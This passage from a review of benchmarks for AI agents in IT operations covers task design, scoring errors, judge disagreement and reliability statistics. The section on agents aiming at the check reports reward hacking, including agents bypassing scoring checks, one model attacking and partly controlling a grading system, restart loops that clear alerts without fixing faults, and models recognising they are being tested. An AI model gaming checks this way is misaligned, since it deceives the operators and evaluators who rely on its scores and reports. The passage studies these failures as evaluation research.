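*StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a later ServiceNow study, suggests that the harness also caused many failures. On 103 of the IT tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 23.3% in a plain harness and 41.7% in Codex. The simulated ticketing system rejects some requests that contain empty fields, and Codex cleans up its tool definitions in a way that reduces these errors. The researchers then had a coding agent improve the plain harness step by step, which raised the score to 43.7%. Some changes corrected the format of requests, and others spelled out working rules, such as updating a ticket's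 priority together with its impact and urgency.

The score also rose by 15.1 points on tasks held back from the tuning, which suggests that the coding agent did not just tailor the harness to the tasks it was tuned on. The same method raised GPT-5.4's score on the 40 public ITBench-AA incidents from 40.0% to 75.0%, with a gain of 31.7 points on held-back tasks. A company that adapts a harness to its own systems might therefore get much better results than a benchmark with a generic harness suggests. Even after adaptation, however, the service-desk agent failed more than half of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 also failed more than half in a separate test, scoring 48.1%.

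### Building, monitoring and deploying software

*DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on several stages of software delivery, using Java and Go projects. Two of its four kinds of task, fixing bugs and writing tests, are ordinary coding. In the other two, the agent must make a project build successfully or watch a running program for problems. The best agent, Claude Code with the 2025 model Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 51.9% of the build tasks and 20.6% of the monitoring tasks.

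The monitoring score is even weaker than it looks. The agent has to name the type of problem, such as a memory leak, and the instructions define five types, so random guessing would score about 20%. The most common mistake, in 37% of the failures examined, was taking a single reading when the agent needed to keep monitoring. A memory leak appears as a trend, so the agent can't detect it from one reading.

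No agent completed any of the tasks that combine all four stages (the paper gives the number of these tasks as both 14 and 18). In some of them, an agent fixed the code despite misidentifying the problem. Agents in SREGym also sometimes repaired faults they had misdiagnosed. Newer models would probably score higher.

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan et al., 2026) focuses on deployment. The agent receives an application's source code and a customer's request, and writes or corrects the files that package and run the application. The researchers then discard the agent's running system and rebuild it only from the submitted files, so an agent that fixed the live system by hand without saving the fix would fail. In a company, the next release can undo such a fix.

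The rebuilt system has to pass four stages:

1. It builds.
2. It starts and stays ready.
3. It responds correctly to requests.
4. It meets the written specification, for example on the number of copies and the handling of passwords.

Seven models each solved between 52.9% and 75.0% of the 136 tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash solved the most. Models failed most often at the second stage, which accounted for 110 of 313 failures. On average, they solved 82.0% of tasks that began with a broken configuration and 51.3% of those that began without one. The two groups contain different tasks, so this gap doesn't prove that repairing a configuration is easier than writing one.

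Human direction may help. One junior engineer working with Claude Sonnet 5 solved 23 of 25 tasks, while the model alone solved 18. But the engineer also had a better harness, and with one participant the difference could be due to chance.

### How the criterion changes a percentage

All five benchmarks check the result of the work, but they differ in what else a pass requires:

| Benchmark | Result | Rules and procedure | Side effects |
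|---|---|---|---|
| InfraBench | The system works; some tasks include a restart | Two tasks require cleanup | Some tasks check that data and neighbouring servers are intact |
| GUIOpsBench | Cloud resources are in the required state | Steps scored separately and not needed for a pass | No separate check |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | The database contains the required records | Company policy is part of the pass | Unwanted changes cause failure |
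| DevOps-Gym | The build works, the tests pass or the diagnosis is right | No separate check | Bug fixes must pass the project's given tests |
| FDE-Bench | The rebuilt system runs and responds | The written specification is part of the pass | Changes outside the submitted files are discarded |

None of these benchmarks has the person who made the request judge whether the result is what they wanted. FDE-Bench, for instance, uses a written specification in place of a customer. If a real customer's specification left something out, an agent could meet it and still not deliver what the customer wanted.

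GUIOpsBench shows how far two reasonable criteria can diverge. As well as checking the final state, Huang and colleagues compared each agent's steps with a reference sequence and calculated an F1 score. For GPT-5.2 on Alibaba Cloud, the results were:

| What the agent could use | Right final state | Match with reference steps (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 13.8% | 14.1 |
| Numbered page elements and several agents | 67.9% | 12.7 |

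The second arrangement did almost five times as well as the first when judged by the final state, but slightly worse when judged by the steps. A console often has several routes to the same setting, so the final state is the better measure for most jobs. It is inadequate when a step matters in itself, such as taking a backup before deleting a database, because an agent that skipped the backup could still leave the right final state. The F1 score is also inadequate in such cases, because it gives a missing backup no more weight than any other missing click.

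The important choice in FDE-Bench is whether to give partial credit. With partial credit, each stage is worth 0.25, and the last two count only if the system has built and started. Ding and colleagues tested this by submitting the original files unchanged. On the repair tasks, this earned an average score of 0.418 but solved none of them, because many of the broken systems could still build and start. On tasks that began without a configuration, it earned 0.004. An agent could therefore score 42% by doing useful work on new deployments or by doing nothing on repairs. Reporting the share of tasks solved avoids this problem.

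### Networks and other thinly tested work

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 publications and other records on network and IT operations. It found comparatively strong public evidence for agents that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less for the riskiest work, in which agents change configurations or act without supervision.

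Network engineers already have programs that test whether a proposed change would cut off a machine or break a security policy, and these programs could also test an agent's proposals. The transition needs checking too, because devices may adopt a new configuration at different times, and traffic can fail in between even if the old and new configurations are both correct. A benchmark that inspected only the final state would miss these failures. NetArena, a benchmark that Ding and colleagues mention, generates its scenarios on demand, so models are less likely to have memorised the answers.

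None of the five benchmarks above reports separate results for capacity planning, deciding whether to approve a change, handing over between shifts, or migrations that last for weeks. Some related work does test change management. EnterpriseOps-Gym includes change tickets, and *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) assigns service-desk and change-management work to different agents. But an agent that fills in a change ticket correctly may still misjudge whether the change is safe to make when the system is busy. DevOps-Gym includes migrations, but they replace one build tool with another in a single session, with no customers using the system.

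Capacity planning would be particularly slow to test on a live system, since nobody knows whether a forecast was right until the demand arrives. Researchers could instead give agents a company's records up to a past date and compare the agents' plans with the demand that followed. They would have to make sure the models had not seen the later records in training.

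## Audits of the benchmarks: errors in scoring and comparison

Benchmarks are software, and their tasks and scoring programs contain bugs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found 28 of its 89 command-line tasks in need of repair. Earlier audits and bug reports had missed half of those 28. Errors can raise or lower scores, and they can reverse the order of two agents even when both scores look reasonable.

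### Checks that pass wrong work

ITBench counts a repair as successful when the alert clears. Clark and colleagues, three of whom also worked on ITBench, report that in 8 of its 18 repair problems an agent can clear the alert by restarting pods in a loop, without fixing the defect. They found this while testing the Stratus harness, which repaired 9 of the 18 problems with GPT-4o. If those nine include all eight, restarts account for nearly all of its 50% score.

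Part of the problem is that a restart clears ITBench's injected faults, so a stricter health check might pass these repairs too. The test needs faults that persist after a restart, such as a wrong setting in a manifest. Before releasing a task, its designers could also confirm that a script that restarts every pod fails to solve it.

Clark and colleagues also object that 6 of the 36 ITBench incident scenarios they counted inject symptoms instead of defects. These scenarios use Chaos Mesh, a tool that can kill pods, drop network packets or slow down processors. Nothing in the application is broken, so the only fix is to stop the tool. This can make a score too low or too high. A sensible response to a slow processor, such as adding capacity, may fail while the tool is running. An agent that finds and stops the tool would pass, but that skill is useless in a real outage.

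Injected symptoms also distort diagnosis scores. Kuvshinova and Jin audited their own agent on ITBench snapshots in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026). In the Chaos Mesh scenarios, the labelled root cause is the injected-fault object itself, which the agent can see in its evidence. On 19 scenarios, the agent scored 0.95 for naming the root cause but only 0.53 for locating the fault, because it could often name the injected-fault object without finding where the problem began.

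SREGym avoids most of this by changing the system directly, for example by giving a service the wrong port, so that the agent has something to repair. Its faults also include killed pods and overloaded hardware, so the difference is one of degree. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the injection tools' pods and log lines from the data for recorded incidents so that they could not reveal the answer.

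ITBench's developers do not appear to have changed the repair check in response. On the project's page, Jha and colleagues announce managed test environments, more than 25 planned scenarios, and tools for recording and replaying incidents. The latest announcement is from January 2026, after the restart result was public but before Clark and colleagues published their criticism. ITBench-AA avoids the restart problem because it does not test repair.

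Coding benchmarks also score some incorrect solutions as correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026), whom Fu and colleagues cite, found that 7.8% of patches on SWE-bench were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' own tests.

### Checks that fail correct work

In 16 of the 28 faulty Terminal-Bench tasks, the check did not match the instructions. One task asked for a faster database query, and the check also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. Twelve tasks had drifted, meaning that something they depended on had changed since their designers wrote them. In others, even the reference solution reached the memory or disk limit. (A task can have more than one defect.)

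These errors mostly lower scores, because an agent can do what the instructions ask and still fail. InfraBench's incident marker, which nearly every agent left open, may be another example. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench repairs such errors simply, by stating the hidden requirement, removing or freezing outside dependencies, and allowing at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution needs.

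Diagnosis tests have a similar problem when a fault has several defensible names. In the currency service example from Cloud-OpsBench, one engineer might blame the Service and another the deployment that created the pods, but exact-match scoring would accept only one answer. Clark and colleagues object to fixed labels for this reason but don't report how often such errors occur, so the size of the bias is unknown.

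Clark and colleagues' own remedy is the checklist judge, which grades a written explanation. ITBench's partial score for near misses also helps, but they consider it hard to extend because it requires mapping how each fault spreads, which is laborious and prone to error. Bi and colleagues use a simpler rule. If a dataset labels services and the agent names a pod, they replace the pod with the service it belongs to before comparing. This gives credit for correct answers that are more specific than the label, but not for less specific ones.

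Exact labels can also be too generous, since many of the correct answers that Wang and colleagues recorded rested on incomplete evidence.

Some benchmark cases lack the evidence an agent would need to justify an answer. Bi and colleagues screened 542 recorded incidents from eight public datasets, including ITBench and both versions of OpenRCA, and only 348 passed. In 56 of the rejected cases, neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the telemetry. In another 69, the system was already disturbed during the period meant to show its healthy state. The 36% rejection rate overstates the share of defective cases, because the researchers also excluded incidents that did not suit their study, such as those with several faults. But if about a tenth of a dataset's cases contain no evidence of the fault, an agent cannot reliably score much above 90%.

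#### Testing a check in both directions

*DDBench* (2026), a benchmark for debugging distributed systems, requires every check to fail on the faulty version of the program and pass on the version with the documented fix. If a check does not do both reliably within five rounds of revision, the developers drop the case. The check accepts any patch that restores the correct behaviour, so an agent doesn't have to reproduce the documented fix.

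Incident-Arena applies the same idea to live systems by running each task with a reference fix and with an agent that does nothing. Fu and colleagues compared their benchmark with twelve others and found none that described such a test for every task. The test catches checks that always pass or always fail, but it can miss a check that accepts a restart loop, because the only bad outcome it tries is the one left by an agent that does nothing.

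Most of these benchmarks also lack healthy systems, where the right response is to change nothing. Of the thirteen, only ORCA-bench, which tests agents on recorded telemetry, fully includes them, with 195 healthy cases among its 1,079 tasks. Without such cases, an agent that always reports a fault receives no penalty for false alarms.

### Judges that disagree

How well model judges agree depends on what they are asked to judge. In SREGym, the default judge's verdicts on diagnoses agreed with a human expert's at a kappa of 0.90, and the three model judges agreed with one another at kappas of 0.76 to 0.94. Fu and colleagues found much less agreement when they asked models to look for reward hacking, which means trying to satisfy a scoring check without doing the task properly.

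Four models read the records of Incident-Arena runs and gave each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 counted as suspicious, and one of at least 0.85 as an exploit. On the 2,272 runs that all four scored, the results were:

| Judge | Suspicious or worse | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
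| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.12 to 0.67, but the judges differed mostly in their threshold for calling a run suspicious and much less about which runs looked worse. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra put 51.0% of runs in the same category. They could have agreed on at most 51.9%, because Astra called only 31.7% of runs honest and Opus 5.5 called only 20.2% suspicious. Astra must therefore have flagged nearly every run that Opus 5.5 flagged.

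A published rate of reward hacking thus depends heavily on the judge. Fu and colleagues' main comparison of models uses GPT-6 Astra, the strictest of the four judges, which also judged its own runs. The table may not represent all 3,000 runs, because judges refused to score many of those it leaves out. Incident-Arena's pass rates are unaffected because programs determine them.

Grading is easier for SREGym's judge, which can compare with a stored answer, than for a judge of reward hacking, which has to infer what an agent was trying to do. Human grades could help here too if people labeled a sample of runs and researchers set each judge's threshold to match those labels. Fu and colleagues tried to include human examples but say the problem needs more work.

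Researchers comparing agents should at least use the same judge for all of them. Kuvshinova and Jin decline to compare their agent with ITBench's published reference agent because different models judged the two.

### Agents that aim at the check

Serious attempts to game a check seem uncommon in operations tests, but the rate can be higher elsewhere. The four judges classed at most 3.2% of Incident-Arena runs as exploits, and attempts to inspect the grading system were also rare in InfraBench. On *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of very long coding tasks, researchers found that agents bypassed the scoring check in 10.2% of runs, according to Fu and colleagues.

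A successful exploit raises an agent's score, but a failed one wastes time and may lower it. Badly written tasks seem to encourage exploits. An early version of Incident-Arena left out information that the agent needed to submit its work. Instead of completing the task, Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading system and gained control of part of it. Fu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in other poorly built tasks, especially impossible ones.

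They now have other agents try to cheat on each task before release and fix the weaknesses these agents find. Clark and colleagues hide SREGym's fault injectors from the agent, whereas AIOpsLab and ITBench do not hide theirs. Both measures block known ways of cheating, but neither team has compared the rate of cheating before and after, so how much the measures help is uncertain.

Developers can also fit an agent to a test, sometimes without meaning to. Kuvshinova and Jin's prompts contained hints about particular kinds of injected fault. Without the hints, the agent's F1 score for naming root causes fell from 0.95 to 0.70, close to the 0.68 of an earlier version. They conclude that most of the improvement since that version came from prompt tuning. However, the earlier version also had hints, so this comparison probably understates the new code's contribution. The drop still suggests that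 the agent might do worse on faults its developers had not anticipated. Other developers could easily run the same check by removing hints and retesting.

### Rankings that hold only on average

Leaderboards usually rank methods by a score pooled over several systems, but a company wants to know which method works best on its own system. Hu and colleagues tested how often the method with the best pooled score is not the best for an individual system. They ran 16 methods on 11 systems from the OpenRCA, RCAEval and PetShop benchmarks. The methods were conventional programs that rank suspected causes from telemetry, not language-model agents.

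For two methods A and B, let Δₛ be A's accuracy minus B's on system s. If there are k systems and the average difference is Δ̄, then

lead = |Δ̄|

spread = √(Σ(Δₛ − Δ̄)² / (k − 1)).

The spread is the standard deviation of the difference across systems. Two comparisons from RCAEval show what it adds (all figures are percentage points):

| A minus B | OnlineBoutique | Sock Shop | TrainTicket | Lead | Spread |
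|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO minus CIRCA | +6.4 | +14.4 | +23.2 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| CausalRCA minus RCD | +7.5 | −21.3 | +4.8 | 3.0 | 15.9 |

BARO beats CIRCA on all three applications. RCD has a better average than CausalRCA but beats it on only one of the three. Across all three benchmarks, 15 leads of one published method over another were larger than their spread, and 14 of them held on every system. Eight leads were smaller than their spread, and six of those reversed on at least one system.

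Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. With three systems, no single difference can be further from the average than about 1.15 times the spread, so a method whose average lead exceeds that must be ahead on all three. With four systems, the limit is 1.5 times the spread. Comparing lead and spread therefore summarises the tested systems well but does not predict the result on a new one. To test prediction, Hu and colleagues left out one system at a time and chose between neighbouring methods by their average on the rest. They chose wrongly in 8 of 36 cases. The lead had exceeded the spread in 4 of those 8, so a large lead gave little protection against a wrong choice.

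The same problem affects agents. In Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra's average pass rate is five points higher than Claude Opus 5.5's, but that lead comes from two of the three applications. On the third, a chat system that supplies 13 of the 20 tasks, Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead, at 57.4% to 55.4%.

Pooling results across systems makes a method's advantage on some of them look general. Hu and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a lead in pooled results also report the number of systems won, tied and lost, and the result on the worst one. On PetShop, for example, RCD leads BARO by 13.5 points on average and wins in three of four traffic scenarios, but loses by 15.4 points in the fourth. With these details, a company whose system resembles the fourth scenario would know to run its own test.

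#### Input data and failed runs

How researchers run a benchmark can affect the results as much as which system they test. For two of its applications, RCAEval supplies two tables of metrics per incident, one with raw measurements and one with a smaller selection. Its documentation matches the smaller table, but its program reads the raw one. On Sock Shop, CIRCA beats RCD by 31.5 points with the smaller table and loses by 9.6 with the raw one. The choice of table reversed 5 of 12 comparisons among published methods.

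A newer version of the data had a similar effect. It includes more kinds of metrics for the same applications, such as disk activity. With this version, BARO identified the database's disk activity as the cause in most OnlineBoutique cases, whatever the real fault, and its accuracy on OnlineBoutique fell from 73.6% to 14.4%.

Some methods failed without any error message. After an update to a software library, CausalRCA stopped analysing the data and listed the suspected causes in the order of the table's columns. It did this in all 30 test cases, and in none after the researchers restored the older library. A duplicated column heading caused the same failure in CIRCA, and removing it raised CIRCA's accuracy on OnlineBoutique from 43.2% to 67.2%. Comparing each ranking with the column order revealed both failures. Such failures lower the affected method's score and make its competitors look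 better by comparison.

The treatment of failed runs mattered less. TraceRCA crashed on 17 of 90 TrainTicket cases and was right in 48. Its accuracy is 53% (48/90) if crashes count as failures and 66% (48/73) if they are excluded. RCAEval's published figure is 66%, so dropping failed cases inflated that score considerably. On this version of the data, however, dropping them changed the winner in only 1 of 71 comparisons between published methods.

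Readers can rarely check for scoring and comparison errors themselves. Hu and colleagues examined 23 papers on root-cause analysis and could access the released data for 21. None of those 21 releases included case-by-case results for every method in the paper's main comparison.

### Hand-built agents and simple harnesses

Many researchers have built root-cause agents that use fixed procedures, specialist roles or voting. They usually compare these agents with a few alternatives on one to three systems, often using data they collected themselves. Bi and colleagues tested five such agents and three simple harnesses on the same 90 cases, drawn from the 348 that passed their screening. One harness gives the model a prepared package of evidence and asks for an answer in a single call, another lets it query the telemetry in SQL, and the third is the coding harness Codex.

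Averaged over three mid-priced models from 2026, the share of cases in which each method's first answer was a true root cause was:

| Method | Type | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Simple harness | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | Simple harness | 72.8% |
| Single call | Simple harness | 65.3% |
| FoA | Best hand-built agent | 53.3% |
| NSigma | Best method without a language model | 38.9% |
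| mABC | Weakest hand-built agent | 15.6% |

(Codex and mABC each ran on only two of the three models, and mABC did not finish every case.)

One incident shows how a fixed procedure can fail. In a demonstration shop, the Kubernetes Service for the inventory program has no pods behind it, so requests from the shopping cart fail. The cart produces errors, while inventory shows no activity because no requests reach it. The SQL agent found log lines showing that inventory refused the cart's connections, then confirmed that inventory's traffic had stopped. FoA matched the incident to a general procedure that never reads logs, and wrongly identified the cart as the cause. mABC followed the failing calls and also identified the cart.

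This comparison was somewhat unfavourable to FoA. FoA's designers expected each alert to state the type of fault, which the agent would use to choose a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would have helped reveal the answer. They also had to rebuild FoA and two other agents from their published descriptions, so the originals may perform better.

The simple harnesses' lead is probably too large for these differences to explain fully, but its cause is less certain. The program dictated none of the model's calls in the simple harnesses and between 10% and 100% of them in the hand-built agents. But FoA was more accurate than RCA-Agent even though its program dictated more of the calls (51% versus 29%), so less control did not mean better results among the hand-built agents. Removing the fixed steps from one agent and testing it again would be more informative than comparing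 different agents.

The result concerns rigid procedures, so knowledge of a company's systems may still help. Rules learned from past incidents helped considerably on OpenRCA, and Bi and colleagues suggest giving the model procedures as optional guidance. The study also covers only diagnosis, whereas on repairs without noise in SREGym, the specialised Stratus harness slightly outperformed Claude Code.

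Weak comparisons make a hand-built design look more valuable than it is. Developers can avoid this by running a simple harness with the same model on the same cases. They also need to repeat the test, because a single run can mislead. Codex with the inexpensive model GPT-6 Luna, for example, scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes through the same cases.

### Leaked tasks and recognised tests

If a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers in training, its score probably overstates how well it would handle new incidents. Benchmarks built on public applications are especially at risk. Some coding benchmarks keep collecting new tasks for this reason, and ITBench withholds most of its scenarios. Fu and colleagues injected new faults into the public applications they used. ITBench-AA's developers could look for leakage by reporting separate scores for its public and private tasks.

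Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83, meaning that, given one record of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Recognising a test could raise a model's score if it takes more care than it would at work, or lower the score if it spends its time looking for the scoring check.

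To make tests harder to recognise, Fu and colleagues wrote plain instructions without the formatting and phrasing typical of AI-written text. This has not been shown to work. It could be tested by giving a model records from both Incident-Arena and real incidents and measuring how well it tells them apart.

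## Calculating production reliability from a test score

Even a benchmark with sound tasks and checks only shows how an agent did on one set of problems. To estimate production reliability from the score, an operator also needs to know whether the agent succeeds consistently, how precise the score is, what kinds of incidents the company has, and how much damage a harmful mistake would do. The arithmetic is simple, but each step adds an assumption that may be wrong.

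### Whether a success repeats

An average success rate does not show whether an agent's successes repeat. Pass^k does, because it is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. It is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of success on task i, and it makes k independent attempts at each of N tasks, then

pass^k = (1/N) × (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ)

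pass@k = 1 − (1/N) × ((1 − p₁)ᵏ + (1 − p₂)ᵏ + … + (1 − p_N)ᵏ).

For the three ITBench scenarios from Jha and colleagues in the earlier pass@1 example, treating the observed rates as the true ones gives:

| Correct diagnoses | All three of three attempts succeed | At least one of three succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 21.6% | 93.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 8 of 10 | 51.2% | 99.2% |
| Average: 50% | 24% | 73% |

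(These scenarios illustrate how much results vary and do not represent ITBench as a whole.)

Cubing the 50% average gives 12.5%, the chance that an agent succeeds on three incidents drawn at random from these scenarios. The 24% is the chance that it succeeds three times on the same incident. The lower figure is more relevant to a company whose incidents rarely recur.

Ten runs also give a rough estimate of each true rate, and raising that estimate to a power tends to overstate pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) recommends instead calculating the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 10 runs, 20 of the 120 possible groups of three qualify, so the estimate is 17% rather than the 21.6% obtained by cubing 60%. This method lowers the average for the three scenarios from 24% to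 21%.

Newer agents score higher but show the same gap. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times on each of 35 ITBench scenarios. The best standard agent, using Gemini 3 Flash, gave the right diagnosis in at least one run on 89% of scenarios, in at least two on 74%, and in all three on 51%. The 89% figure is of limited use in an incident because, as the paper notes, checking which diagnosis is right can require acting on the system, which is itself risky.

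Consistency also depends on the harness. The same researchers built one in which a program decides which component to examine next, and the model judges only whether that component is a cause, a symptom or healthy. With this harness, the share of scenarios that GPT-5.1 got right in most runs rose from 8.6% to 86.1%. When the researchers put the procedure in the prompt instead of using the program, none of the three models tested got more than 2.9% of scenarios right in most runs.

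Models with similar average success rates can differ widely in how often they succeed on every one of many attempts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, including internal IT support. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, a gap of 9 points. Opus 5 succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of tasks and Kimi-K3 on 17.6%, a gap of 30 points. An operator could safely delegate far more work to Opus 5 than to Kimi-K3 if its tasks resemble the tested ones.

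All these calculations assume that repeated attempts are independent and involve the same task. Jha and colleagues attribute the variation in ITBench partly to small changes in live telemetry, and Wang and colleagues note that the same injected fault can vary in severity from run to run. Incidents that recur in production probably vary even more.

#### Other measures of reliability

An agent may repeat its successes under fixed conditions and still fail when someone rewords the request. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. One consistency measure is the average over tasks of

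(2pᵢ − 1)².

This measure equals 1 for a task the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for one it solves half the time. It is 0.35 for the three ITBench scenarios. Because an agent that always fails also scores 1, the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years on customer-service and general-assistant tasks. Reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the assistant tasks. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence came closer to their success rate. But they did not consistently get better at telling their own successes from their failures, and on the assistant tasks some of the newest models got worse at it. An operations agent would need this ability to decide which incidents to hand to an engineer. Neither set of tasks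 covers IT operations, so the trend there could differ.

### How precise the score is

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the problems it could have included, and another sample would have given a different score. For tasks marked pass or fail, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a 95% interval of

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n),

where s is the score and n the number of tasks. The leading model at the launch of ITBench-AA scored 47% on 59 tasks, so its interval is 47% ± 13 points, or 34% to 60%. The true interval is probably narrower, because Artificial Analysis and IBM award fractional scores and average three attempts per task, both of which reduce the spread.

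It would be wrong to use all 177 attempts as n, which would shrink the margin to 7 points. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty:

variance of the score = (V + W/r) / n.

V is the variance in true success rates between tasks, W is the average variance between attempts at the same task, and r is the number of attempts per task. More attempts per task reduce only the W term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, while treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

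The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error for one reading test. Counting ITBench's 21 distinct faults instead of its 420 runs raises the standard error of GPT-4o's 13.8% score from 1.7 points to as much as 7.5.

#### Comparing two agents

The top two models at ITBench-AA's launch were one point apart, or 0.6 of a task. If they had been tested on separate sets of 59 tasks, a difference of up to about 18 points could have been due to chance at the usual 95% level.

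They faced the same tasks, however, so a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's score from the other's on each task, can be more precise. The standard error of the difference is

√(A² + B² − 2cAB),

where A and B are the two models' standard errors and c is the correlation between their scores across tasks. As an illustration, if c were 0.9 and each standard error 6.5 points, a lead would need to be about 6 points to stand out from chance. A one-point lead would still mean little.

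Averaging repeated attempts also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, a difference in scores must reach 11 points to be convincing without pairing or averaging, and 2 to 4 points with both.

Researchers often run a benchmark only once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Depending on the configuration, an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an improvement of two or three points in a single run may be noise. Scores on an operations benchmark with a few dozen tasks would usually vary more, because they average over fewer tasks.

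### The company's mix of incidents

No number of extra attempts can correct for a test whose mix of problems differs from the company's. If results are available for each type of incident, an operator can reweight them:

production success = Σ (share of incidents of type j × success rate on type j).

Claude Code's overall SREGym result without noise, 60.7%, combines 60.8% on problems carried over from older benchmarks, 70.5% on similar ones and 28.2% on new kinds of failure. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of a company's incidents were of the new kinds and a quarter were of each of the others. The expected rate would be

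0.5 × 28.2% + 0.25 × 60.8% + 0.25 × 70.5% = 46.9%.

This estimate fits the company better but is less precise, because half of its weight comes from the 13 new problems that Clark and colleagues tested. Its margin of error is up to about 13 points, compared with 10 for the original score. Repeating the calculation with the results from the runs with noise gives 51.5%, mainly because Claude Code happened to do better on the new failures in those runs.

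Reweighting assumes that test problems of a given type are as hard as the real ones, and that every real incident belongs to a tested type. The second assumption is easy to relax by giving a range instead of a single estimate. If a fifth of real incidents belonged to no tested type, the estimate would range from 37.5% (0.8 × 46.9%) if the agent solved none of them to 57.5% if it solved them all.

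Each incident type's share should come from the company's own records. An operator mainly concerned with lost service could also weight incidents by minutes of downtime. If one type accounted for 5% of incidents but 40% of downtime, the agent's performance on it would barely affect an estimate weighted by count.

### When acting alone saves time

A success rate also leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose an agent tries every incident first and an engineer takes over if it fails. Let

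- t be the time the agent takes,
- T be the time an engineer takes,
- s be the agent's success rate,
- h be the chance that the agent does serious harm, and
- H be the time needed to recover from that harm.

An engineer working alone takes T. With the agent, the expected time is t, plus (1 − s)T for the incidents it fails to repair, plus hH for the harm. The agent saves time if

t + (1 − s)T + hH < T,

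which simplifies to

t + hH < sT.

In SREGym without noise, Claude Code repaired 75.6% of failures and took an average of 702 seconds, or about 12 minutes. The other two inputs are illustrative values. An engineer takes 60 minutes, and a harmful mistake loses 24 hours. Without any harm, the agent would save 0.756 × 60 − 12, or about 33.4 minutes per incident. Harm cancels this gain when h reaches 33.4/1,440, or 2.3%, which is about one incident in 43.

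The threshold is sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the illustration | Harm rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.3% |
| Harm costs 4 hours | 13.9% |
| Harm costs a week | 0.33% |
| An engineer needs only 20 minutes | 0.22% |
| Only 40% of incidents get a sound repair | 0.83% |

The last row is plausible. In Incident-Arena, only 53% of the runs that restored the service also passed the safety checks. If the same share of Claude Code's repairs in SREGym passed such checks, its success rate would fall from 75.6% to about 40%.

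The formula also assumes that someone notices a failed repair at once and that the engineer then takes the usual time to fix the problem. An agent that wrongly reports success can leave customers without service for much longer, and a failed repair can make the next attempt harder. But the evidence an agent collects may speed up the engineer's work, and the two could work in parallel. Engineers cause accidents too, so h should be the harm the agent adds beyond what engineers would have caused.

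Having an engineer approve each action changes the result considerably. If, for example, approval took 5 minutes and stopped 80% of harmful actions without blocking any good ones, the agent could propose harmful actions in up to 9.8% of incidents before the gain disappeared. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same distinction, arguing that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

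An average saving may not justify the risk. With a harm rate of 1%, well below the 2.3% threshold, the agent in the original illustration would save about 63 hours over 200 incidents, after subtracting the time lost to harm. But it would also cause an average of two day-long outages, and many companies would refuse that trade. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters.

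Their separate safety score multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity, much like hH, but the most severe violations count only four times as much as the mildest. In operations, losing a customer database could do hundreds of times as much damage as setting a wrong limit, so estimating severity in hours or money would be more useful.

### How much a clean test record proves

A test in which an agent does no harm does not show that h is zero. If the true rate is h, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on h with 95% confidence:

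h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 90 runs without harm, one for each SREGym problem, the limit is 3.3%. That is above the 2.3% threshold, so a benchmark of this size could not show that the agent saves time, even if no run caused harm. Ruling out a 2.3% rate would take about 130 runs without harm. If a mistake wasted a week, the threshold would be lower, and ruling it out would take about 900.

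Running the 90 problems three times gives 270 runs, but they are not independent, because an agent that avoids a hazard once will often avoid it again on the same problem. The limit therefore falls between 1.1% and 3.3%.

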